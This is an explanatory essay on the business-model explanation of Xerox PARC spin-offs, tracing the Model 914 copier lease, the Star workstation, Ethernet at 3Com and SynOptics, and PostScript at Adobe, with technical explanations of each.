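# Companies spun off from Xerox PARC and the business-model explanation of their success and failure

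## Xerox, its copier business and what a business model is

Xerox Corporation is an American maker of copiers and printers. In 1970 it founded the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a laboratory in California whose researchers invented much of the technology later used in office computing. Other companies, including several founded by former Xerox researchers, made much of the money from those inventions. A spin-off is a new company that takes technology and at least one researcher from an existing firm, its parent, with or without the parent's approval. Between 1979 and 1998, 35 spin-offs left Xerox's research centers.

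*The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) attributes the success or failure of PARC's spin-offs to their business models. A business model is the way a firm turns a technology into income: what it offers, to whom, how it gets paid, what it makes itself and what it leaves to others. Starting with a single copier, the paper argues that Xerox's managers judged PARC's inventions by the way copiers earned money, and that the spin-offs that did well found another way to earn it. A similar question now comes up in AI safety, where a technique for making AI systems behave as intended may need an organization other than the team that devised it.

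### The Model 914

Chester Carlson, a patent attorney with a physics degree, invented xerography in New York in the late 1930s. The process relies on a material that conducts electricity only when light falls on it. A plate coated with the material receives a static charge in the dark, and then light projects an image of the page onto it. The charge drains away from the bright areas and stays where the page has ink. Powder with the opposite charge sticks to those places and then transfers to a sheet of paper, where heat melts it into the surface.

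More than 20 large companies turned Carlson down, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Making Copies*. Battelle, a nonprofit research institute, took up the work in 1944 and three years later licensed the process to Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper in Rochester, New York. Haloid renamed itself Haloid Xerox in 1958 and Xerox in 1961. It spent $12.5 million developing an automatic office copier, more than its total earnings for the 1950s, according to Xerox's *The Story of Xerography*. The resulting Model 914, introduced in 1959, weighed nearly 650 pounds and printed on ordinary paper.

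The copiers already common in offices sold for about $300 and needed special paper. Their makers charged a modest markup on the machine and a much higher one on the supplies, as razor companies do with razors and blades. The average machine made 15 to 20 copies a day. The 914 cost about $2,000 to manufacture, and its supplies cost about as much per copy as other copiers' did.

Haloid looked for a large partner to sell the 914, but Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined. Before declining, IBM commissioned a study from Arthur D. Little, a respected consulting firm. Its analysts could not find a use to which the 914 was especially well suited, and they doubted that customers would spend thousands of dollars on a machine to make a few hundred copies a month. They concluded that it had "no future in the office-copying-equipment market". This conclusion was sound given their assumptions.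 At 20 copies a day for five years, the purchase price of a $2,000 machine comes to more than 8 cents a copy, compared with a little over 1 cent for a $300 rival.

Not every company refused for this reason. Lacey (1979), the federal judge in *Van Dyk Research Corp. v. Xerox Corp*, an antitrust suit against Xerox, found that Bell & Howell, which also saw the 914, had engineering objections because its staff disliked the moving lens. He also described a committee inside Haloid that had considered going ahead without IBM. Peter McColough, later Xerox's chief executive, listed the risks for the committee but recommended going ahead. The company had no factory able to make the 914, its sales and service force was too small, and it would need a great deal of capital because customers would probably rent most of the machines.

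Haloid considered three ways of charging. An outright price that covered the $2,000 manufacturing cost would look absurd beside $300, from a company few buyers knew. A flat monthly rent high enough for a reasonable profit would also deter many customers. Haloid therefore charged by use. A customer paid $95 a month, which covered the first 2,000 copies, and 4 cents for each additional copy. Haloid did all the servicing, and the customer could cancel on 15 days' notice.

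The table below shows the lease figures for one machine, assuming 20 working days a month. The last column is the $2,000 manufacturing cost divided by the monthly bill, and it leaves out what Haloid spent on service, supplies and selling.

| Copies a day | Copies a month | Monthly bill | Months to bring in $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | $95 | 21 |
| 100 | 2,000 | $95 | 21 |
| 500 | 10,000 | $415 | 5 |
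| 1,000 | 20,000 | $815 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | $1,615 | 1.2 |

The second row shows how big a risk Haloid was taking. Nine in ten of the copiers then in use made fewer than 100 copies a day. If offices had kept copying at the same rate, nine in ten customers would have paid only $95 a month, for a machine they could return at two weeks' notice. Haloid's own engineers guessed that the heaviest users might make 10,000 copies a month, which is the $415 row.

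Customers used the 914 far more than expected. The first companies to receive one made 2,000 to 3,000 copies a day, Smithsonian magazine reports. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom give 2,000 a day as the average for all users, which is probably too high. At that rate, the 10,000 machines Xerox had shipped by the end of 1962 would bring in $1,615 a month each, or $194 million a year in total. Xerox's total revenue in 1961 was just under $60 million, according to the Centre for Computing History's *The Xerox 914 is the first office copier for sale*. Fast growth could explain some of that gap. The question doesn't need to be settled here, because even at 1,000 copies a day a machine brought in its manufacturing cost in two and a half months.

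Xerox's net income rose from $2 million in 1959 to $22.6 million in 1963, and its revenue reached $2.5 billion in 1972. It is hard to say how much of this growth came from the lease, partly because nobody sold a 914 outright in 1960 for comparison. Lacey attributed the success to the technical breakthrough as well as the pricing. Patents also kept other firms out. Xerox refused all licenses for plain-paper copying, and IBM's first plain-paper copier did not arrive until 1970. The lease does explain how a $2,000 machine got into offices that were paying $300 for a copier, and it shaped what Xerox built next.

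### Fast machines and complete systems

A 914 made seven copies a minute, so 2,000 copies took nearly five hours of continuous running, and an eight-hour day allowed 3,360 at most. A busy customer could therefore reach the machine's limit, and Xerox did not collect the 4 cents it would have charged for each additional copy. David Kearns, later the company's chief executive, described a slow copier as "money plucked out of our pocket".

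So Xerox built faster copiers. The Model 2400 of the mid-1960s made 40 copies a minute, the 3600 of 1969 made 60, and the 9200 of 1974 made 120. The 9200 took seven years and, by Xerox's best estimate, about $300 million to develop and put into production.

Because a broken copier earned nothing, Xerox employed its own repair technicians. Its most valuable customers were the large corporations and government offices that had the most to copy, and it reached them through its own sales force. It also did its own research, built most of its products, financed its customers, and made paper to be sure that sheets would feed properly. Xerox sold a complete system of hardware, supplies, installation and service.

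Slow, cheap copiers fit poorly with Xerox's business model. Japanese manufacturers entered that part of the market in the 1970s with different prices and sales channels. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, made Xerox license its patents and offer machines for sale as well as on lease. By the end of the decade, Xerox earned a modest profit on equipment and made most of its money on service and supplies, so its income still rose with the number of copies customers made.

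### Six functions of a business model

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom noted that people often used the term "business model" but seldom defined it. They defined it by six things a business model has to do, and the 914 illustrates each of them.

| Function | The 914 in 1959 |
|---|---|
| State the value proposition: what the product does for a customer that the customer will pay for | Good copies on ordinary paper, with no machine to buy |
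| Choose a market segment and a way of charging it | Offices; $95 a month, then 4 cents a copy beyond 2,000 |
| Lay out the steps from making the product to delivering it, and the complementary assets, meaning whatever else the firm needs in order to profit from the invention | Haloid makes, places and repairs the machines; it needs a factory, sales and service staff, and money to own thousands of copiers |
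| Estimate the costs and the possible profit | About $2,000 a machine before the first payment; a good return only if customers copy far more than before |
| Place the firm in its value network: the suppliers, resellers, makers of matching products and customers around it | No partner, after the refusals; direct dealings with customers; 3M and Kodak as rivals |
| Set a competitive strategy for gaining and keeping an advantage | Patents, and no licenses for plain-paper copying |

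The parts of a business model depend on one another. Arthur D. Little's analysts assumed that copiers would be sold outright, since everyone sold them that way, and on that assumption they could not find a value proposition. When Haloid changed how customers paid, the value proposition became attractive, but the company's costs rose because it now had to own and maintain every machine it placed.

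Chesbrough and Rosenbloom conclude that a technology has no single value of its own. Its latent value is what it could earn under some business model, even one nobody has found yet. This idea is useful but hard to disprove, because when a product fails, one can always say that a better model existed and nobody looked hard enough for it. Supporting the claim therefore requires cases in which someone did find a better model.

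Chesbrough and Rosenbloom distinguish a business model from a strategy in three ways. First, a business model begins with what the customer gains, while writers on strategy focus more on defending profits against rivals. Second, a business model usually leaves out how the business is financed and what shareholders get in return. Third, scholars of strategy usually assume that managers have plenty of reliable information and choose by calculation, while Chesbrough and Rosenbloom assume that managers know only part of what they need to know and that past success biases how they interpret it. The first two differences are matters of emphasis, especially as competitive strategy is itself one of the six functions of a business model, but their argument about Xerox depends on the third.

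They borrow the concept of a firm's dominant logic, which the management scholars C. K. Prahalad and Richard Bettis described in 1986. A dominant logic is the habits of judgement that managers draw from past success and apply to new proposals. These habits save time and let people in different departments work toward the same thing, but they also lead managers to drop proposals that do not fit, often without much analysis. At Xerox, the habit would have been to ask how many copies, or how much service and supplies, a new product would sell to a large customer.

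Outsiders cannot observe a dominant logic directly, and inferring it from the proposals that managers turned down risks circular reasoning. Better evidence would be managers applying the old pattern to a product that it suited poorly. Xerox's first big computer product comes close to that.

### PARC and the Star

McColough became chief executive in 1968, as growth in copier revenue was starting to slow, and he wanted Xerox to move into computing. In 1969 the company bought the computer maker Scientific Data Systems for about $1 billion, but shut it down in 1975. PARC, which Xerox founded between those years, went much better. Its researchers had few restrictions on what they studied and generous budgets, around $20 million a year according to Fortune's *Xerox xooms toward the office of the future* (1981).

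During the 1970s, researchers at Xerox PARC built personal computers with a graphical interface, which let users point at pictures on the screen. They linked the computers by Ethernet, which connected the machines in a building over a shared cable. They also wrote forerunners of Microsoft Word and of PostScript, a language for describing pages to a printer. PARC's laser printer suited Xerox's high-volume copier business and earned the company a great deal of money from 1977 on.

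Xerox brought the computers to market in April 1981 as the Star, a workstation for professionals such as financial analysts and chemists. One Star cost $16,995 according to Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, or $16,595 according to the DigiBarn Computer Museum. A single Star was of little use alone, and a three-user system with network equipment and a shared printer cost over $100,000, about half of it for the workstations. Customers could not add other firms' equipment or software. Xerox's own sales force sold the system, mainly to the thousand largest American companies, and its field staff maintained it.

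Xerox sold the Star through the organization that had grown up around the 914 copier, which sold directly to large customers, serviced the machines itself and supplied everything they needed. It did not carry over the pricing that had made the 914 affordable to try. An office could try a 914 for $95 and give it back, whereas Xerox initially offered the Star for purchase.

The Star sold slowly. In February 1984 Xerox cut the price of one model from $15,055 to $9,995. The Wall Street Journal's *Xerox Corp. Unveils 2 Star System Models; Cuts Price on Another* (1984) blamed the slow sales on the high price and on operating problems in early versions. Company officials had already admitted to doing a "lousy job" of marketing computers. Two Xerox managers, George Hartmann and Mark Myers, wrote in a chapter of *Managing Technical Risk* by Branscomb, Morse and colleagues (2000) that the market was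 not ready, that Xerox knew too little about what customers needed and that no industry made products to go with the Star. The program buyers turned out to want was the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, which ran on the IBM personal computer.

The Star was early, expensive to build and at first unreliable, which would have hurt it under any business model. But its lack of complementary products came from Xerox's business model, because Xerox had chosen a closed system that outside programmers could not write software for.

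Xerox also ran computer projects like copier projects, according to a former PARC employee. The employee told Fortune in 1981 that the company "drowned us in cash and the controls that come with cash", an approach that suited copiers but was too slow for office systems, which changed constantly. Copiers also dominated the company's accounts. Office products brought in perhaps $300 million of Xerox's $8.2 billion in revenue in 1980, while copiers and duplicators still earned an operating margin of about 23 percent. Almost any new computer business would have looked small and doubtful beside the copier business.

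Some PARC researchers thought Xerox was moving too slowly, or objected to its insistence on closed, complete systems, and left to start companies that sold single pieces of the technology. Many such founders turn to venture capital, money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares and usually a board seat. If the company grows, it may make a public share offering, selling its shares to the public for the first time. That raises money, lets the early investors sell their shares, and gives the company a market value that anyone can compare with the parent's.

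## 3Com and SynOptics: selling Ethernet to users of other firms' computers

Two of the most successful spin-offs, 3Com (founded in 1979) and SynOptics (1985), sold equipment for Ethernet, the network that linked the Star's computers. Their business was connecting computers, not making them, and most of their customers owned machines from IBM, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) or other manufacturers.

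### How Ethernet works

In the early 1970s PARC was building a personal computer called the Alto for its researchers and a laser printer for them to share. Robert Metcalfe's job was to connect these machines. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert Metcalfe* (2006), he recalled a colleague's sketch of a network of fast switches that would route messages around the building. Metcalfe thought it too complicated, and he disliked the "rats' nests" of cable that already ran from PARC's terminals to a central room. In May 1973 he wrote a memo describing a simpler network, in which every computer would tap into a single cable running down the hallway.

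Each message a computer sends reaches every other computer on the cable. The message carries the address of its destination, and the other machines ignore it. If two computers send at once, they garble each other's messages, which engineers call a collision.

Ethernet has no central machine to assign turns, so every computer's network card follows the same procedure. The card listens to the cable and holds its message while another machine is sending. When the cable is quiet, the card sends its message but keeps listening, because a second machine may have started at almost the same moment. If it detects a collision, it stops, waits for a random time and tries again. The wait is random because two machines that waited equally long would collide again. After each further collision, the card doubles its average wait.

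Metcalfe took the random waiting from ALOHA, a radio network at the University of Hawaii whose terminals did not listen before sending. Suppose every ALOHA message takes the same time to send, and terminals start an average of G messages in that time, at random moments. A message gets through only if no other message starts within one message-length before or after it starts, which has probability e^(−2G). Successful messages therefore fill G × e^(−2G) of the channel's time, which is at most about 18 percent.

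Listening before sending removes most of this waste. A message is at risk only until its signal reaches the far end of the cable, because after that every other machine can hear it and waits. PARC designed its cable to run up to a mile, which a signal covers in roughly 8 millionths of a second. At PARC's speed of 2.94 million bits a second, a 4,000-bit message takes about 1,360 millionths of a second to send, so it is at risk for less than 1% of that time.

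Metcalfe also found that the ALOHA channel jammed with almost any traffic if the average wait was too short, and that little got through if it was too long. Ethernet doubles the wait after repeated collisions, which lets it adjust to how busy the cable is.

A network card is worth more to its owner when it can reach more machines. Ten computers can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. The value probably grows more slowly than the number of pairs, because most pairs will never exchange anything. PARC's researchers noticed the benefit of a larger network early. At first they treated the Ethernet card as an optional part of the Alto. Then someone removed a fitting from the end of the cable, and all ten people on the network stood up to see what had gone wrong. Once every Alto had a card, researchers could write programs that assumed a network. For instance, idle machines tested their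 own memory and reported faults to another computer so that technicians could repair them early.

Computers can communicate over a network only if they follow the same standard. In the late 1970s computer manufacturers were designing networks that connected only their own machines, partly to keep customers from buying elsewhere. A company that sold network cards but not computers first needed several manufacturers to agree on one design.

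### The $1,000 license

Metcalfe left Xerox in January 1979, impatient with its slow progress toward selling Ethernet, and became a consultant. The next month Gordon Bell of DEC asked him to design a network that would avoid Xerox's patents. DEC made minicomputers, mid-sized machines that several people shared through terminals. Metcalfe refused, but at the same meeting one of them (neither remembers which) suggested asking Xerox to cooperate. DEC already bought printing mechanisms from Xerox, and Xerox bought DEC's computers. Metcalfe drafted a letter for Bell to sign, then brought in Intel, which was looking for a use for a new chip-making process. In June, when an alliance of the three firms looked likely, he founded 3Com, short for "computer communication compatibility".

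Xerox gave Metcalfe a non-exclusive license to its four Ethernet patents for a single payment of $1,000, and offered DEC and Intel the same price. According to History of Computer Communications' *DIX (Digital Equipment Corporation, Intel, and Xerox)*, Xerox wanted commitments from DEC and Intel more than money. Intel had to make Ethernet chips, DEC had to make a low-cost transceiver (the part that joins a computer to the cable), and all three firms had to support Ethernet in future products. David Liddle, who negotiated for Xerox, recalled that McColough thought trading patent rights for such commitments was a great idea. According to Network Computing's *Metcalfe*, Liddle also said that licensees could not change the technology, since everyone's products had to work together.

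Xerox closed the Star to outside software but deliberately opened Ethernet, the network it ran on. Liddle explained the reasons in History of Computer Communications' *Robert Metcalfe and the Founding of 3Com*. Competitors were telling customers that Ethernet was expensive and always would be, so Liddle wanted a chip maker to lower the cost of parts. He also wanted to tell buyers that Xerox's machines would connect to other firms' equipment. Many offices had already committed to Wang, DEC or IBM, and an open network gave Xerox a way to sell them printers and workstations.

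The three firms also had a legal reason for openness. Their lawyers worried about antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so the firms agreed to publish their specification and kept marketing staff out of the technical meetings.

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom accept that Xerox chose this policy deliberately, but they argue that it considered only what Ethernet could do for its existing businesses and gave little or no value to other uses. They infer this from the license terms, but Liddle's account partly contradicts it. He said he "wanted to start an industry", so he expected other companies to sell Ethernet equipment, while Xerox planned to make money from the machines the cable connected.

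A much higher fee could also have driven away the other firms whose chips, computers and software for Ethernet made 3Com's cards valuable. Asking for shares in 3Com would have carried less risk, and Xerox did ask for shares when SynOptics left six years later.

DEC, Intel and Xerox published the Ethernet specification on September 30, 1980, and submitted it to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets technical standards. IBM objected and proposed Token Ring, in which computers take turns by passing around permission to send. General Motors wanted a third design for its factories. After a long dispute, the IEEE decided to issue a separate standard for each. Nineteen companies endorsed Ethernet in December 1982, while IBM did not release its standard Token Ring products until 1986.

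### 3Com turns to the IBM PC

3Com supported itself at first by consulting. Exxon, which was trying to enter the office equipment business, paid for 3Com's first three products in return for a license to use them. In October 1980 Metcalfe began looking for venture capital. His business plan covered transceivers, adapters, servers, switches and software, and he later described it as 3Com, Cisco, Nestar and Sun "all in one diagram". Investors saw no market for these products, since the IBM PC was still ten months away. They also feared competition from IBM and DEC, and some objected that Exxon already had rights to the technology.

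Metcalfe presented the plan to nearly 40 groups of investors. A Boston firm offered $21 a share but never completed the deal. At the end of February 1981, on the day 3Com ran out of money, three Silicon Valley funds invested just over $1 million at $13 a share. They insisted on an experienced manager, and 3Com hired Bill Krause from Hewlett-Packard as president. Krause replaced Metcalfe as chief executive in 1982, after sales fell far short of the forecast, and Metcalfe took over sales and marketing.

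3Com's early hardware connected minicomputers and workstations, and cost about $5,000 for the first machines. Its largest customer was Sun Microsystems, a new workstation company whose weekly orders rose from 50 cards to 200. Sun warned that it would eventually build Ethernet into its own circuit boards, but 3Com's sales staff still wanted an improved version of the card. 3Com did not have enough engineers to develop both that and a card for the IBM PC, and it chose the PC card.

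IBM, which was developing Token Ring, had refused to buy such a card. Metcalfe bought a PC anyway and left it on a table outside the engineers' cubicles. They opened it and saw that a new chip from Seeq Technology would let them fit the transceiver onto the card. A thinner cable could then run straight to the computer, with no separate box. The design broke the standard that 3Com had just helped to write, although the IEEE later added the design to the standard. 3Com shipped the card, called EtherLink, in September 1982. Intel's own Ethernet chip was late because its designers kept adding features.

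EtherLink let an office share expensive equipment. A company could buy one PC with a ten-megabyte hard disk, connect a printer to it and let several cheaper PCs use both. No suitable software existed, so 3Com wrote its own.

Metcalfe had expected to sell through 3Com's own sales force, as most of the industry did. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom trace his change of mind to a directory of network vendors that he and his wife compiled and sold for $125 a copy. They write that it showed him how many independent sellers 3Com could use. Metcalfe, however, told the Computer History Museum that the directory was a collection of manufacturers' brochures, meant to prove that a market existed. As late as 1982 he was still building a sales force, and he sent a production engineer who had never sold anything to cover the eastern United States.

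The spread of computer stores along with the IBM PC seems to have mattered more. The most important chain for 3Com was Businessland, which served corporate customers and had staff to visit and support them. 3Com trained retailers to install and maintain networks. "We lucked out," Metcalfe said. Sales grew from hundreds of cards to thousands and then tens of thousands, and 3Com went public in March 1984.

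Nestar, founded in 1978, had network products for the Apple II before 3Com had any hardware, but it sold them directly because it thought networks were too complicated for stores. Metcalfe believed 3Com won because it ignored the Apple II and sold through retailers. His interviewer, Leonard Shustek, who had co-founded Nestar, saw a lot of truth in this but added that Nestar had also bet on Token Ring. Nestar's revenue never passed $10 million, and it closed in 1986. Comparing 3Com with Nestar comes closer to testing the business-model explanation than comparing it with Xerox, because both were small companies that sold similar products to similar offices through different channels. The test is still rough, because Nestar also failed to raise American venture capital and chose a computer that few companies adopted.

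Ungermann-Bass was a stronger rival. It started a month after 3Com but raised its first $1.5 million a year before 3Com raised money, and in 1981 it sold the first independent product that met the Ethernet specification. It led the market for minicomputer networks, where customers were mostly scientists and engineers. It sold to them through its own sales force or through value-added resellers, firms that combine other companies' equipment with their own software and services. The sale of a large installation could cover the cost of a salesperson's visits, but the sale of a few cards for desktop computers probably could not.

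Chesbrough and Rosenbloom suggest that early success may have locked Ungermann-Bass into this model. Neill Brownstein, who invested in Ungermann-Bass, instead argued that it had already taken the minicomputer market, so 3Com had little to lose by turning to PCs. Both explanations fit the timing, but there is little other evidence for either. Ungermann-Bass was not a failure. It went public in June 1983, nine months before 3Com, at a value of $48 million, and the computer maker Tandem later bought it, according to IEEE Milestones' *Ethernet Timeline*.

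### SynOptics and the wire already in the walls

As networks grew, the shared cable became a nuisance. It was hard to bend around corners, and one bad connection could disconnect every computer and was difficult for technicians to find. Ronald Schmidt, whom PARC hired in 1980 to run Ethernet over fiber-optic cable, found a better layout in which each computer has its own cable to a central box called a hub. The hub repeats whatever arrives on one cable to all the others. It works like a single shared cable, so computers still listen before sending and wait when transmissions collide. But a broken cable now cuts off only one machine, and all the cables meet in one place.

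In 1984 IBM announced a cabling system for office buildings that had the same star-shaped layout. It used shielded twisted pairs, which are copper wires wound around each other inside a metal covering. IBM intended the wiring for all its equipment, including Token Ring. Ordinary Ethernet could not use it, so a building wired by IBM would need separate Ethernet cable, which few owners would want to pay for. Schmidt got his version of Ethernet running over IBM's kind of wire.

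Schmidt's business partner was Andrew Ludwick, a Xerox employee who looked for PARC technology worth selling. According to *Synoptics* (Holloway and Morgridge, 1998), the two tried and failed to interest Xerox's divisions and existing Ethernet suppliers in Ethernet over telephone wire. In 1985 Xerox let them leave with a license in exchange for shares in their company.

Sources disagree about what SynOptics's founders planned to sell. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom report that they meant to supply complete fiber-optic networks, with installation, field service and a sales force for large customers. They realized only after starting the company how valuable it was to run Ethernet over copper that IBM's customers had already installed. According to Thomas Derdak's company history, *SynOptics Communications, Inc*, Ludwick's plan centered on IBM's wiring before he left Xerox. The company's name supports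 the first account. The founders incorporated it as Astra Communications and soon renamed it SynOptics, an odd choice if they had already given up on fiber. If Derdak is right, though, SynOptics is a weaker example of a spin-off finding its business model after leaving the parent.

SynOptics made most of its progress with copper wire. Its first product, LattisNet, was a hub for a building's wiring closet. It ran Ethernet at 10 million bits a second over the same wire that carried 4 million with IBM's first Token Ring. Customers kept their existing wiring, and resellers handled installation and service so SynOptics didn't have to.

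In 1987 SynOptics extended the idea to unshielded twisted pairs, the telephone wire found in most American offices. Many engineers expected radio interference to ruin the signal. Twisting the wires reduces this problem because interference then affects both almost equally, and the receiver measures only the difference between them. By using telephone wire, an office could often install a network without opening its walls. SynOptics's revenue rose from $6.1 million in 1987 to $40.1 million in 1988 and $176 million in 1990.

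SynOptics showed that full-speed Ethernet over telephone wire could sell, but it did not write the standard that followed. In 1990 the IEEE approved 10BASE-T, Ethernet at 10 million bits a second over twisted pairs. Richard Bennett, who had served on an IEEE group for low-cost networks, claimed on the mailing list *Internet History* (2019) that the hub layout came from his group. According to a message in the same exchange, 10BASE-T came from people who had worked on StarLAN, an earlier and slower network over telephone wire, and they departed from SynOptics's design in some details. 3Com had proposed its own twisted-pair version, but the IEEE did not adopt it.

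The table sets each company's first plan beside the business it ended up with, using Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's version for SynOptics.

| | First plan | Later business |
|---|---|---|
| 3Com: product | Almost every part of a network | Mainly Ethernet cards for the IBM PC |
| 3Com: sales | Its own sales force | Computer stores and other resellers |
| SynOptics: product | Complete fiber-optic networks | Hubs and cards for copper wire already in buildings |
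| SynOptics: sales | Its own sales force for large customers, resellers for small ones | Resellers, who also handled installation and service |

### Would Xerox have done the same?

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom think that 3Com's business model would not have emerged inside Xerox. Xerox would have been selling a cheap card that made the IBM PC more useful while trying to sell the Star to the same companies. It could have reached the customers through its own computer stores, where 3Com sold EtherLink, but the obstacle would have been deciding to make the card at all.

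But companies with no copier business hesitated too. IBM rejected the card for its own computer, and DEC, which had helped create the standard, shipped no Ethernet products until late 1983. These firms also judged networks by what they would do for their own machines. That supports the general idea of a dominant logic but makes Xerox's copier business look less important as a cause.

For SynOptics there is less need to guess what Xerox would have done, because it had the chance and turned it down. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom explain that Xerox's managers would have had little reason to speed up IBM's networks. This is a little misleading, because LattisNet ran Ethernet instead of Token Ring on IBM's wire, so it took business from IBM and protected the network that Xerox's own products used. Xerox's real estate consultants also argued that Schmidt's layout would solve the cabling problems in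 the company's offices.

Xerox therefore had a reason to accept, but it refused. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that it did so because hubs would have helped sell few Xerox machines. Derdak reports that people at Xerox doubted Ethernet would work over telephone wire or that customers would buy it in that form. Other Ethernet suppliers and several venture capitalists also turned the founders down. None of them had a copier business to protect, so technical and commercial doubts probably explain at least as much of Xerox's refusal as its business model does.

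### What became of 3Com and SynOptics

3Com lost the market for network software to Novell. Novell's NetWare let several users work with the same files, while 3Com's software at first gave each user a separate section of a shared disk. The loss hurt 3Com less than it might have, because NetWare ran on any company's network cards and its success increased demand for 3Com's. 3Com later worked with Microsoft to try to beat Novell, but the attempt failed and 3Com wrote off $90 million.

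In 1987 3Com merged with Bridge Communications, which made equipment for linking separate networks. Metcalfe recalled that the merged company had two people for every senior job and that they spent two years fighting. Meanwhile, Cisco took the lead in the market for linking networks. Metcalfe retired in 1990, when the board chose Eric Benhamou, who had come from Bridge, as chief executive. 3Com merged with the modem maker U.S. Robotics in 1997, a deal Metcalfe called a "horrible debacle". The stock market still valued 3Com above Xerox in June 2000, but by then PC makers were building Ethernet into their machines, as Sun had done earlier. Hewlett-Packard bought 3Com in 2010.

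SynOptics had the market for its kind of hub to itself in 1988, but its share had fallen to about 40 percent by the end of 1991. Its main competitor, Cabletron, charged less, and SynOptics cut most of its prices by about 40 percent. Its profits fell, but its revenue kept growing and reached $388 million in 1992. In October 1994 it merged with Wellfleet Communications to form Bay Networks, according to Wikipedia's *SynOptics*. The Canadian telephone equipment maker Nortel bought Bay Networks in 1998 and went bankrupt in 2009.

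## Adobe: licensing PostScript to printer makers

Ethernet let the computers in an office share a laser printer, but they still needed a common language for describing the pages to print. Adobe Systems sold one, called PostScript. Charles Geschke and John Warnock founded the company in December 1982 after leaving PARC, where Geschke ran the printing and graphics laboratory and Warnock worked for him. They planned to sell complete publishing systems, but within a year they were licensing software to a company that wanted to make its own printers.

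### How a page description language works

A laser printer builds a page from tiny dots. At 300 dots per inch, a letter-size page has about 8.4 million of them, which take up a megabyte of memory. A typesetter, the machine that prepares pages for commercial printing, might use 1,200 dots per inch and need 16 times as much memory. With a page description language, the computer sends instructions for drawing the page, and a program inside the printer, called an interpreter, works out which dots to print. The same instructions can drive both a cheap office printer and an expensive typesetter.

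Other printers already took simple instructions, such as what text to print, where and in what size, but each manufacturer had its own set. PostScript, by contrast, is a full programming language. Markoff and Robinson wrote in BYTE magazine that a Macintosh sends its printer a program (*Adobe Systems and the Postscript Language*, 1985). For example, "100 100 moveto 200 100 lineto stroke" draws a horizontal line 100 units long. A program can also repeat steps or translate other commands. Apple's computers used a drawing system called QuickDraw, so Adobe wrote a PostScript program that ran in the printer and converted QuickDraw's commands.

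Letters were the hardest part. PARC stored each letter as a bitmap, a fixed pattern of dots, and an artist had to adjust the pattern by hand for every size. PostScript stores the letter's outline instead. For example, the left stem of a capital H might run from 100 to 200 units across on a grid where 1,000 units equal the type size. In 24-point type at 300 dots per inch, the type size is 100 dots, so the interpreter multiplies every coordinate by 0.1. The stem now runs from 10 to 20 dots across, and the interpreter fills in the space between its edges.

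Curved letters use Bézier curves. Each curve has two end points, P₀ and P₃, and two control points, P₁ and P₂, which pull it into shape. As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve passes through the points

(1−t)³P₀ + 3(1−t)²t P₁ + 3(1−t)t² P₂ + t³P₃.

Doubling the coordinates of all four points doubles the size of the curve and keeps its shape, so one outline serves for every size.

Small type can print unevenly at low resolution, though. In 10-point type at 300 dots per inch, each stem of the H should be 4.17 dots wide. If the printer fills every dot whose center falls inside the outline, the left stem comes out 4 dots wide and the right stem 5. Readers notice a stem that is a quarter thicker than its neighbor. At 1,200 dots per inch, the stems would be about 17 dots wide and could differ by only one dot.

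Warnock solved the problem by adjusting the outline before filling it. The interpreter moves the points slightly so that the edges of the stems line up with the rows and columns of dots, which makes both stems of the H the same width. It does this once for each letter and size, then keeps the resulting pattern in memory and reuses it.

### From Interpress to PostScript

*PostScript* (Brock, 2022) traces the language back to the Design System, which Warnock helped write at the computer graphics company Evans & Sutherland before he joined PARC. The Design System was a language that described three-dimensional scenes by their geometry. At PARC, Warnock and Martin Newell rewrote it for printing and screen display and named it JaM, for "John and Martin". Between 1979 and 1981, six researchers, including Warnock and Geschke, combined JaM with older methods to produce Interpress, which Xerox wanted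 for the Star and its printers.

Interpress awkwardly combined shapes that it could draw at any size or angle with Xerox's fonts, which were bitmaps in fixed sizes. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Warnock, part 1 of 2* (2017), Warnock said he had never really believed that anyone could make it work.

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom write that PostScript's technology came from Interpress. Warnock disagreed, saying at the Computer History Museum's *Desktop Publishing Pioneer Meeting* (2017) that the two had nothing in common except their designers. He had a legal reason to distinguish them, because Xerox's lawyers had once told him that JaM belonged to Xerox. He had answered that JaM was a variant of the Design System, which Adobe had licensed from Evans & Sutherland in return for shares. Pearson's *Laying the Foundation*, a chapter from a history of Adobe, also places PostScript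 much closer to JaM than to Interpress. But Warnock had developed JaM at PARC, so Adobe took technology from Xerox on either account.

### The argument with Robert Adams

Geschke and Warnock wanted Xerox to make Interpress an open standard, as it was doing with Ethernet. Robert Adams, who headed the printing division and later ran Xerox's venture fund, could not see how the company would make money if it gave the technology away. According to Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, the argument lasted more than a year before the two men left.

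The founders put more emphasis on delay. Xerox adopted Interpress as its internal standard, but Warnock recalled that the company refused to publish the language until all its printers could run it. In a recording broadcast by the radio station KENW (2021), Geschke remembered hearing that Xerox took seven years to bring out a product. Both explanations may be true. Adams's objection came from how Xerox earned money, while a seven-year product cycle would have held back a new technology even if everyone had agreed on how to charge for it.

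Adams had a good case. His division sold printers, and an open language would have let customers switch from Xerox to another company's printers and keep using the same software. Opening Ethernet helped Xerox sell printers, but an open printer language would also have helped its competitors sell theirs. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom concede that Adams was at least partly right, since Xerox's business model might never have benefited from an open Interpress.

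Adobe published the PostScript language but charged for the interpreter and the fonts. It kept Warnock's method of adjusting letters as a trade secret because a patent would have revealed it to competitors. Warnock worked out that method only after he left Xerox, so the product Adams turned down was less complete than the one Adobe sold in 1985 and lacked the part that was hardest to copy.

Like Adams, Doug Brotz, a PARC researcher who became Adobe's fourth employee, was skeptical. He thought that of all the companies to come out of PARC, this one was "guaranteed to fail".

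### How Adobe's plan changed

The founders first planned to open print shops, where businesses would drop off files and collect the printed pages later. William Hambrecht, the venture capitalist who backed them, talked them out of it and hired a consultant to help them write another plan. Under the new plan, Adobe would combine workstations, laser printers and typesetters into complete publishing systems for large companies such as Boeing. Geschke told Content Magazine that this plan got them their funding. Hambrecht's firm invested $2.5 million, according to the history of Adobe.

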